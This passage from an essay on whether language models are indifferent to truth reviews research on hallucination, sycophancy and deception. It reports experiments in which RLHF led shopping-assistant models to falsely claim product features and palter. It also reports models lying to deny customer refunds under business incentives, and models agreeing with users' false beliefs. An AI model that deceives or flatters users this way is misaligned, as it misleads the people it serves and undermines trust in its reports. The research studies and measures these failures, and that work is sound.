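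The argument is right about the friend who said "three hours", because nothing connected the number to his sleep, but it is wrong about the capital of Canada. A model predicts "Ottawa" because many people who knew the answer wrote it down. If Canada had a different capital, they would have written that instead, and the model would predict it. The model's answer therefore depends on the facts, through other people's writing, whether or not anything in the model cares about the truth.

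Among people, too, caring about the truth can help keep statements accurate, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. A sincere astrologer cares a great deal about the truth but is usually wrong. A newsreader may not care whether tonight's unemployment figure is right, but viewers can still rely on it because statisticians compiled it and editors checked it.

Routledge's example is a compass, which is similar to the thermometer. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. A reader objected in a comment on the article that the magnetic and geographic poles are in different places. The objection improves the analogy, because a compass misleads most where magnetic and geographic north differ most, and navigators correct for the difference using charts.

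The surviving part of the argument explains why errors should appear wherever the likely continuation is not the true one, as with PGGB. But it doesn't establish a minimum for how often ordinary questions are like this, and it doesn't rule out adding something that corrects the errors or makes the model decline to answer.

### Predictions that can be checked

Hicks and colleagues do think that the label helps people predict what models will do, and their paper contains several forecasts that evidence can support or undermine:

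- Connecting a model to a database or search engine will not cure its false statements. If models misperceived the world, real sources ought to help, whereas a bullshitter would use the sources only to sound more convincing.
- Training models to reason step by step probably won't solve the problem completely.
- When someone asks a model to support a false claim, it will rarely check itself, and will add more false claims.
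- People who think of a model as a bullshitter will be better at foreseeing its mistakes than people who think of it as hallucinating.

The paper's claim about databases is stronger than its evidence. Hicks and colleagues write that attempts to connect models to real sources have failed. One of their examples is ChatGPT's connection to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does calculations and looks up data. They say this connection moderately improved ChatGPT's performance on simple mathematics. They cite 2023 tests in which Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson gave GPT-4 a set of 105 original problems in science and mathematics. Davis and Aaronson reported that Wolfram Alpha and a second tool, which ran computer code, significantly improved GPT-4's performance, but that GPT-4 often couldn't put a problem into a form the tools could use.

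Hicks and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for such failures: the model writes its database query the way it writes everything else, by estimating what a query would look like. But a badly formed query usually produces an error message or no result, which a program can detect and then try again, so this fault is easier to fix than a false sentence in an essay. Later tests of legal research tools have found that retrieval lowers the error rate but still leaves many errors.

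The forecast that reasoning won't "completely" solve the problem is hard to test because any remaining error would confirm it. Hicks and colleagues add that the resulting system might be a broader form of AI and no longer a large language model. If people excluded every improved system for that reason, the claim about language models could never be wrong, but it would also stop applying to the products people use.

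"ChatGPT is bullshit" bases its forecast about self-checking on a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang and colleagues, who showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to justify it. But when Zhang and colleagues presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The models could therefore often have caught the error if a developer had added a checking step.

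Nobody seems to have tested whether the label "bullshit" helps people predict a model's mistakes. Researchers could easily do this by describing a model to one group as a bullshitter and to another as prone to hallucination, then asking both groups to predict which of 100 questions it will get wrong.

### Does the claim about design survive post-training?

The paper describes ChatGPT's next-word prediction but leaves out the later stages of training. This omission matters because the whole argument depends on what developers designed the model to do.

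RLHF, a later stage of training, seems at first to support Hicks and colleagues' argument. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on people's preferences makes the model indifferent to truth, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and leaves a "reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer would never raise its score.

That is too strong, and the reward model's formula shows why. Take pairs of answers in which one is true and the other false, and suppose people prefer the true one with probability q. The scores that fit these choices best give the true answer an average lead of

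ln(q / (1 − q))

The lead is zero only if q is exactly one half, when people choose as though truth made no difference. If they prefer the true answer three times out of four, it leads by about 1.1 points. If the false answer is more persuasive and they prefer the true one only 40 per cent of the time, the true answer trails by about 0.4 points. That deficit is still a serious worry, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF is associated with greater indifference to truth on the paper's own measure.

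Other kinds of post-training reward correct answers directly. A blog post, *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, objects that Hicks and colleagues ignore training of this kind in mathematics and code. In a simplified version of one common method, a model attempts the same problem eight times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its result matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, however convincing the attempt looks. If three attempts are right, the average score is 0.375. The training algorithm then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, each in proportion to its distance from the average, which is 0.625 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one.

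In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported on a model called R1-Zero, which it had trained by rewarding correct answers and a required format. During this training, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model still produced one token after another, and nobody had given it a concern for truth, but the rewards had changed which tokens were probable.

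Some systems were designed with correctness in mind even before Hicks and colleagues wrote. On step-by-step reasoning, they cite a 2023 OpenAI paper by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, who paid people to mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions as right or wrong. Lightman's team then trained a second model on those marks and used it to pick the best of many attempted solutions. Its choices were right for 78 per cent of a sample of competition problems, compared with 72 per cent when the second model was trained only on whether final answers were right.

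A defender can say that a model trained this way aims to match an answer key and still doesn't care about truth. That may well be so, but it supports only the part of the argument that supposes ChatGPT has no intentions, and that part implies nothing about error rates. The claim that developers design models to be convincing rather than accurate did seem to imply something about error rates, but it is no longer true of mathematics and code.

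It may still be true elsewhere. No program can mark an essay on the causes of a war, so people's preferences remain the main guide there. And for facts that follow no pattern, like the meaning of PGGB, a model trained with an answer key learns only the answers in the key. It might also learn to decline other questions of this kind, but that depends on how "I don't know" is scored. A student who bluffs in exams will bluff less if wrong answers lose marks, even without caring more about the truth. This fits Frankfurt's remark about people who have to talk beyond their knowledge, since the occasion for bullshit goes away when they no longer have to talk.

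### Bullshit that checking could stop

Fisher accepts much of what Hicks and colleagues say about present models but denies that models must bullshit. Fisher worries that their definition presupposes a speaker. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without saying anything, and if a model has no intentions, it may not say anything either. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting", which requires no mental states, as issuing a statement in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the statement is true.

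The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction, where nobody wants reliable information. Apologies raise a similar difficulty. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that people don't expect an apology to track the truth the way an assertion does, so Frankfurt's charge of bullshit doesn't apply when a chatbot apologizes for a mistake.

By Fisher's definition, a model's factual answers are bullshit unless something checks them. A program could compare a draft with reliable sources before the user sees it, pass a calculation to Wolfram Alpha, or fetch a statement from a document. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT produced a story set in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a soaked but smiling Major. Fisher knew of no such incident. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same prompt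 by saying there was no record of one. It looked as if OpenAI had added a check, but other users still got false accounts from similar prompts, so the two answers are weak evidence of any lasting change.

Fisher says that a system can stop bullshitting and still be wrong. The sources it consults may be mistaken or unreliable, so long as something takes account of truth. Fisher imagines a model that assesses every output and releases only the ones it judges false. That model would not be bullshitting, yet if its judgments were accurate it would never say anything true. A model that correctly answers "Paris" from memory, without any check, is still bullshitting. Mindless bullshit can therefore decrease while errors increase, and a proof that models always bullshit in this sense would not establish a minimum error rate above zero.

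David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan proposed in 2025 that "bullshit" should describe a model's output, not the process behind it. Wyatt sets out their reasons in the talk *Output first*. Models tuned for correctness do appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Comparing them to human bullshitters also suggests that they could have cared about truth. And Hicks and colleagues' account makes everything a model writes bullshit. Wyatt contrasts two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit and the review helpful, but Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit.

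Wyatt doesn't think these reasons are decisive, and accepts that a more sophisticated account of the process might answer some of them. Hicks and colleagues might also defend being unselective on the grounds that readers can't tell good output from bad by looking at it. This is a fair warning to readers who have no way to check, but it is less persuasive as a claim about the system, because a developer can compare the system's answers with the facts and find out which kinds of question it handles well.

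By Wyatt's own definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. Being bullshit in this sense is still different from being false. In an example Wyatt takes from the philosopher Florian Cova, a waiter in Nice describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The description is loosely accurate, but it doesn't help the customer decide what to order.

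On Wyatt's account, something is bullshitting while it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether a model is bullshitting therefore depends on the task and the model. By this definition, a model that invents references in 60 per cent of its reading lists is bullshitting when it compiles them, but a successor that does so in 5 per cent is not. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a post whose author also wrote another reply, reports informal tests that suggest the same dependence on task and model. The author gave models the same prompts in shuffled order and noted whether they flagged uncertainty, asked for clarification, accepted corrections or produced polished filler. Output that resembled bullshit appeared where models seemed to favour sounding right over being right. The post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

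## An experiment that measured indifference to truth before and after training

Hicks and colleagues inferred ChatGPT's indifference to truth from how its developers built it. In *Machine Bullshit* (July 2025), a team led by Kaiqu Liang at Princeton University tried to measure indifference by comparing what a model told customers about a product with its answers to direct questions about the same product. They did this before and after a round of training, so the results show whether indifference can change while the network's design stays the same.

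### The Bullshit Index

The team's measure, the Bullshit Index, needs two numbers for each statement. The first, p, is the probability the model gives to the statement being true, which the researchers call its internal belief. In practice it is the probability that the model answers "yes" to a direct question. The second, y, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The index is

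BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements:

r = (mean p where y = 1 − mean p where y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, which measures how much the beliefs vary, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 1 means that the model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs, while an index near 0 means that they nearly always match its beliefs or nearly always contradict them.

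Suppose a model has four beliefs about a television, and consider four ways it might report them to a customer:

| Statement | Belief (p) | Sincere | Lying | Indifferent | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K resolution | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It has Wi-Fi | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It plays 3D films | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It has an OLED screen | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation (r) | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.65 |
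| Bullshit Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.35 |

For the sincere model, the average belief is 0.85 for the statements it affirms and 0.15 for those it denies. The standard deviation is 0.354 and q is one half, so r is 0.7 / 0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99.

Now suppose the catalogue is wrong and the television has no Wi-Fi. The sincere model has told the customer something false, but its index is still 0.01, because the formula doesn't include the facts. The index would be the same even if all four beliefs, and therefore all four claims, were false. Honest mistakes therefore score low, and so do consistent lies, which differ only in the sign of r. A model has to follow its beliefs in order to reverse them, much as Frankfurt's liar has to pay attention to the truth.

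The eager model shows a weakness in the index. Its claims do depend on its beliefs, since it assigns a higher probability to every statement it affirms than to the one it denies. It scores 0.35 because it says "yes" too readily. The index can therefore rise because a model needs less confidence to say "yes" or because it ignores its beliefs. If the model affirmed all four statements, the index would be undefined.

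### The shopping assistant

The researchers started from 1,200 invented shopping scenarios. In each, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature. The model also has a catalogue, hidden from the customer, that lists eight features of each product. For the cheapest product, the researchers wrote three versions of the entry for the requested feature: the product has it (positive), the product lacks it (negative), or the catalogue doesn't specify (unknown). That made 3,600 scenarios. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to find the feature there, which creates an incentive for a false "yes".

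They tested Llama-3-8b, a small model that Meta released in 2024, before and after RLHF that rewarded customer satisfaction at the end of the conversation. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the feedback in place of humans by playing the customers and picking the better of two conversations. Another language model then classified each of the assistant's replies by whether it described the feature as present, absent or uncertain.

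In one scenario, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. The catalogue listed the button for two ovens but had no information about it for the third, which was the cheapest. Before the training, the model reported this correctly. Afterwards, it said all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

The table gives the percentage of replies that described the feature as present. The team also tested an older model, Llama-2-7b, with similar results.

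| Catalogue entry | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Negative | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

When the catalogue didn't specify the feature, the right reply was some form of "I don't know". Llama-3-8b gave such a reply 62.3 per cent of the time before training and 9.7 per cent after. Averaged over the three versions, the share of its replies that matched the catalogue fell from about 71 to 44 per cent.

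The researchers measured the link between catalogue and claim with Cramér's V, a statistic that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. After training, Cramér's V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

The researchers reject the explanation that the training damaged the model's grasp of the facts. They found that the trained model often claimed a feature even when its answer to the direct question gave that feature a low probability. In their view, the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

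Llama-3-8b had the same architecture and the same catalogue in its prompt before and after training. The reward changed its numerical weights, and with them how closely its claims followed its beliefs. Indifference to truth, measured this way, therefore depends on training and is not fixed by architecture. This matters for the pessimistic inference because "ChatGPT is bullshit" treats the architecture and the indifference as one thing.

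The experiment doesn't show how low the rate of false claims could go. The original model's rate was 11.8 per cent, but nobody had tried to make that model as honest as possible.

### How far to trust the numbers

Both models were small and already old when the paper appeared. The simulated customers also rated the assistant before finding out whether the product had the feature, so the training could easily encourage flattery and dishonesty. The result is good evidence that training can increase indifference to truth, but poor evidence of how indifferent commercial chatbots are.

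The measure of belief is also crude. The direct question allowed only "yes" or "no", even when the catalogue left the matter open, and the researchers accept that such probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They checked whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others. It did so well for highly capable models but much less well for weaker ones. One answer from a model as small as Llama-3-8b may therefore not reliably predict its answer to a differently worded question.

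Using a model as judge adds another possible source of error. Besides sorting the claims, the judge model looked for four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. All four became more common after the training. When the team asked 1,200 people to look for the same four kinds, the people barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judge model matched the majority of them in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. The disagreement among people weakens the findings about misleading language but not the index, which depends on the simpler question of whether the reply said the product had the feature.

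Paltering still deserves attention, because a count of false statements would miss it. The researchers scored each customer's decision at up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. They estimate that paltering lowered a customer's score by 0.49 before the training and by 0.89 after it.

*Machine Bullshit* also reports indexes close to the maximum for two larger models, 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are weak evidence of indifference to truth because they come only from scenarios with a stated flaw, such as a risky investment fund, where "yes" was the right answer to every question about belief. If a model's beliefs hardly vary, they can't correlate strongly with anything, whatever it tells the user. The printed correlations also don't match the indexes. GPT-4o's is −0.13, which would give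 an index of 0.87, so the correlations look ten times too large.

### What a different reward does

The same group had already tried changing the reward in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The simulated customer decides what to buy, and a model then simulates the outcome, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution. The customer judges the conversation only after learning the outcome. A false "yes" that would have pleased the customer immediately now tends to lower the model's reward.

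The researchers tested the result on 200 people, who shopped with help from one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. At the end of the conversation, the two groups were almost equally satisfied, rating the ordinary RLHF version 3.74 out of 5 on average and the hindsight version 3.69. After buyers learned whether their product had the feature they needed, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the RLHF version but was almost unchanged at 3.71 for the hindsight version. On the purchase scale, customers of the RLHF version averaged −0.16 and those of the hindsight version 0.43. The rate of regret was 64 per cent with the RLHF version and 23 per cent with the hindsight version.

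People gave the honest assistant and the misleading one nearly equal first ratings because they couldn't tell them apart while talking to them, so training on these immediate reactions could hardly favour honesty. The hindsight method gave raters the missing information before they judged.

The hindsight version also did modestly better outside shopping. On a general test of hallucination, where higher scores are better, it averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the RLHF version. RLHF therefore had almost no effect on this test, even though it made the model far less honest about products. Liang and colleagues did not report the Bullshit Index for the hindsight version, so the study shows that this version misled people less but does not show that its claims followed its beliefs more closely.

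A separate group reached a similar result with a different measure. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a speaker's statements left a listener's beliefs from the truth. Models trained with RLHF were deceptive at an average rate of 43 per cent. A model trained with a reward that penalised deception deceived 77.6 per cent less than other models trained to follow instructions.

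In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain mathematically why the reward matters so much. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised form of RLHF they analyse, training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is now the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

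Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20 per cent of its replies, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one, and β is 3, training multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, and the model now agrees about 83 per cent of the time. If the correcting replies score one point more instead, training divides the odds by 20, and agreement falls to about 1 per cent. The starting model and the training method are the same in both cases. A larger β or a larger gap in reward could bring the rate arbitrarily close to zero, so the formula sets no minimum error rate. However, real training only approximates the formula, and someone has to supply a reward that reliably favours the correction.

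That last condition is often not met. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to people's preference for replies that agree with them, and rewards that favoured agreement were common in their experiments. They also derive a penalty for agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible.

### A related test on models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the shopping experiment on 2026 models. The nearest test is in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which also separates lying from not knowing, though without the Bullshit Index. The researchers first asked a model a neutral question, such as whether a customer was entitled to a refund to the original payment card. If it answered correctly, they had it play a customer-service agent whose private instructions gave a business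 reason to deny the refund but never told it to lie.

The rate of false claims varied widely among the eighteen models. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made none under this pressure, and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in about 53 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in the shopping experiment, in about 48 per cent. The test used only 64 cases, each run with three levels of customer trust, so a result of zero doesn't rule out a low rate of lying. But it is hard to explain such different rates by something that all language models lack.

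The researchers also trained a few models further. Training for honesty significantly reduced false claims, in line with the hindsight study. Training that favoured the company did not significantly increase them, unlike training in the shopping experiment. The training runs were small, so this difference may not mean much, but it is a reason not to assume that every commercial reward will make a model dishonest.

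### Is indifference built in?

In *The Polite Liar*, published in November 2025, Bentley DeVilling argues that RLHF produces indifference to truth "by design". A model with no access to shipping records may say that a package will arrive "within 3-5 business days", because the people who rate answers prefer a confident reply to an admission of ignorance. On this view, the shopping experiment only made RLHF's usual effect easier to see.

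DeVilling identifies a real tendency, which the findings on sycophancy support. But the essay describes the design of a reward, which it proposes to change by asking raters to favour answers that admit uncertainty and to penalise unjustified confidence. If that remedy can work, indifference is not a permanent property of language models, or even of RLHF. The essay is conceptual and reports no new data, so it doesn't show whether the remedy would work. Two months earlier, *TruthRL* (2025) had described training that scores a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a hallucination −1, so that a guess has a higher expected score than an abstention only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

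DeVilling makes a stronger point about calibration. A model that is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", users can't tell that 15 are wrong. The Bullshit Index also misses this problem because it records each claim only as "true" or "false", so a model could score well on it while expressing far more certainty than it has.

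A philosopher might object that a correlation is not the same as concern for truth. Landes does not discuss the index, but holds that even a model's correct answers are bullshit because nothing in the model cares about them, and on that view a high correlation would make no difference. *Machine Bullshit* uses "effective" belief and intent to mean how a model represents the facts and which outcomes it favours. These don't have to involve caring in Landes's sense.

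The objection is sound, but it doesn't help the pessimist. If the index captures part of what Frankfurt meant by indifference, indifference comes in degrees and developers can change it. If it captures none of it, Llama-3-8b was completely indifferent to truth both before and after training, yet its false claims about missing features rose from 12 to 68 per cent. Indifference that stayed constant can't explain that rise. At most it could explain why the rate can't fall below some minimum under 12 per cent, and the experiment gives no evidence of such a minimum.

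## What models register internally about what they know

The Bullshit Index is meaningful only if a model holds information that its claims can match or contradict. Similarly, training a model to say "I don't know" depends on some internal difference between recalling a fact and making one up. Without that difference, rewarding abstention can teach the model to avoid certain kinds of question, but not to identify the ones it would get wrong.

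In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published early evidence of such a difference in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know". They had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Large models did fairly well at both, but P(IK) was less well calibrated on kinds of questions not covered in training. The paper did not determine what inside a model produced these estimates.

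### The circuit for known names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) later traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A single neuron in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so they built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to an answer. Because the approximation is imperfect, they checked their conclusions by changing the strength of features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed.

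When they gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like this one normally end with a sport, so the model supplied one. When they asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and answered that it could find no definitive record of him. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference between the two chat answers as follows:

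1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so these are on by default whatever the question.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, also by default, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned a lot about the person, features for that person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the other two groups.
4. Once the "can't answer" features are weak enough, the features that push towards naming a sport decide the output.

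Only Jordan's name triggers the third step. The features that push towards naming a sport are also active for Batkin, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, once choosing chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

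They also found a case in which the circuit failed without their intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which held back the refusal even though the model couldn't supply a correct title. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy as well.

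The interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they changed what the model wrote. But the researchers had to change the features by much more than the features naturally vary, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. They take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

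"I don't know" responses can also have causes other than ignorance. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the same model was told to act as a preschool student and asked about the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know. Without that instruction, it gave the right answer. Features for role-playing a child had strengthened the "I don't know" response.

### Does the signal exist in other models, and do they use it?

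Related features appear in models from other companies. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on unknown names. One of these was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men", but not on "Michael Jordan" or "12 Angry Men". Strengthening this feature made the chat version of the smallest model refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and removing the feature's influence from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

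Ferrando and colleagues found these features with a tool trained on the base model, which had only been pretrained. So the distinction between known and unknown names arises while a model learns to predict text, before anyone rewards it for admitting ignorance. Post-training seems to connect this distinction to declining to answer.

That connection can be missing. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models of different sizes about famous, obscure and invented athletes, writers, musicians and cities. He trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell famous names from invented ones using a model's internal activity just before it began to answer. The probe scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in every model on AUROC, a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models could not have relied only on the odd look of invented names, because a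 simpler measure separated famous names from real but obscure ones almost as well.

Yet the models refused only twice and hedged only once in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people. Recognising a name also didn't mean knowing the facts. Under strict marking, the largest model answered correctly every time for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none.

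Other models do use their confidence to decide whether to answer when they are allowed to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice and allowed it to decline only the second time. Its confidence in its first answer predicted whether it declined, with an effect about ten times that of other factors, such as the question's difficulty or topic.

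| GPT-4o's answers to 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to decline | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Option to decline | 300 | 134 | 566 |

Wrong answers fell by almost two thirds, but right answers also fell by more than half. If GPT-4o had declined 566 questions at random, about 158 wrong answers would have remained, so most of the drop in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than its decisions about when to decline did, with an AUROC of 0.90. The instructions may have made it too cautious, because they included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them had one.

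Kumaran and colleagues also changed the confidence signal directly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025. As they raised it from its lowest setting to its highest, the share of questions the model declined fell from 66.5 to 7.0 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer changed much less, from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. These figures imply that false answers rose from about 14 to about 43 per cent of all questions, although the model had neither learned nor forgotten any facts. The researchers had to leave Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4 per cent of questions. The figures show that such a signal can control abstention, but they don't show how well the newest models use it, because all these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

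### Semantic entropy

Another way to detect guessing is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. Answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, so a second model first groups them. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the semantic entropy is then

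H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times what PGGB stands for. If all ten answers mean the same, there is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. If five answers give one meaning, three give a second and two give a third, the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

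Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The developer can set a threshold and have the system decline any question whose entropy is above it.

*Hallucination Detector*, a summary of the study, reports that the method's average AUROC over five sets of questions and six models was 0.790. This means that if you take one question the model got wrong and one it got right, the one it got wrong has the higher entropy about 79 per cent of the time. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.691. A version of Kadavath's method, in which the model judges whether its most likely answer is true, scored 0.698.

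If all ten answers are "Perfect Guard Group Buy", the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic". The method targets what he and his colleagues call confabulations, false answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's consistency check on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, also misses consistent mistakes.

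Newer methods need less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, introduced by Jannik Kossen and colleagues later in 2024, that estimates semantic entropy from a model's internal activity without the repeated answers. But measuring internal activity before the model answers hasn't replaced sampling. In Brzezinka's tests, semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.71 to 0.83 at distinguishing famous athletes from invented ones, worse than internal measures. It was often better at the harder task of distinguishing right from wrong answers about famous athletes, where it reached 0.87 and the internal measures gave inconsistent results. Internal activity before the answer mostly reflects whether the name is familiar to the model, whereas disagreement among answers reflects whether the model has a stable answer.

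### Probes for belief

A more ambitious project is to identify which statements a model represents as true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity, and the probes did well even on subjects they had not been trained on. The result seemed to be an early step toward a lie detector for language models.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly classified only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones correctly, which is worse than guessing. After further training that included negated sentences about companies, they still got only 53 to 60 per cent right. The probes had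 apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If p is the probe's output, between 0 and 1, training minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The first term is smallest when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it makes both terms zero, even though it is right only half the time. In two of the three layers reported, the probes came close to doing this, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent.

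Better data might fix the trouble with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and most of those are also widely believed. A probe might therefore detect whether a sentence is both true and commonly believed, rather than just whether it is true, and still score well in every test. It would then be least reliable on questions whose answers nobody has labelled, which is where people need it most. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a probe may extract information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, if your uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise or fall, you can forecast well by reversing his predictions, even though he doesn't believe your forecasts.

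Later work has dealt with much of the problem of negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements got negated ones systematically backwards in early layers but classified them well in middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had used only late layers, which may be part of the reason their probes failed. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed separating a general signal for truth from another that reverses under negation. *Social Priors* (2026) applied their method to Qwen3-32B, and the general signal separated true from false perfectly among both plain and negated statements. On new statements, its median AUROC across 15 adapted versions of the model was 0.96. But at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it typically caught only half of the cases it was meant to find.

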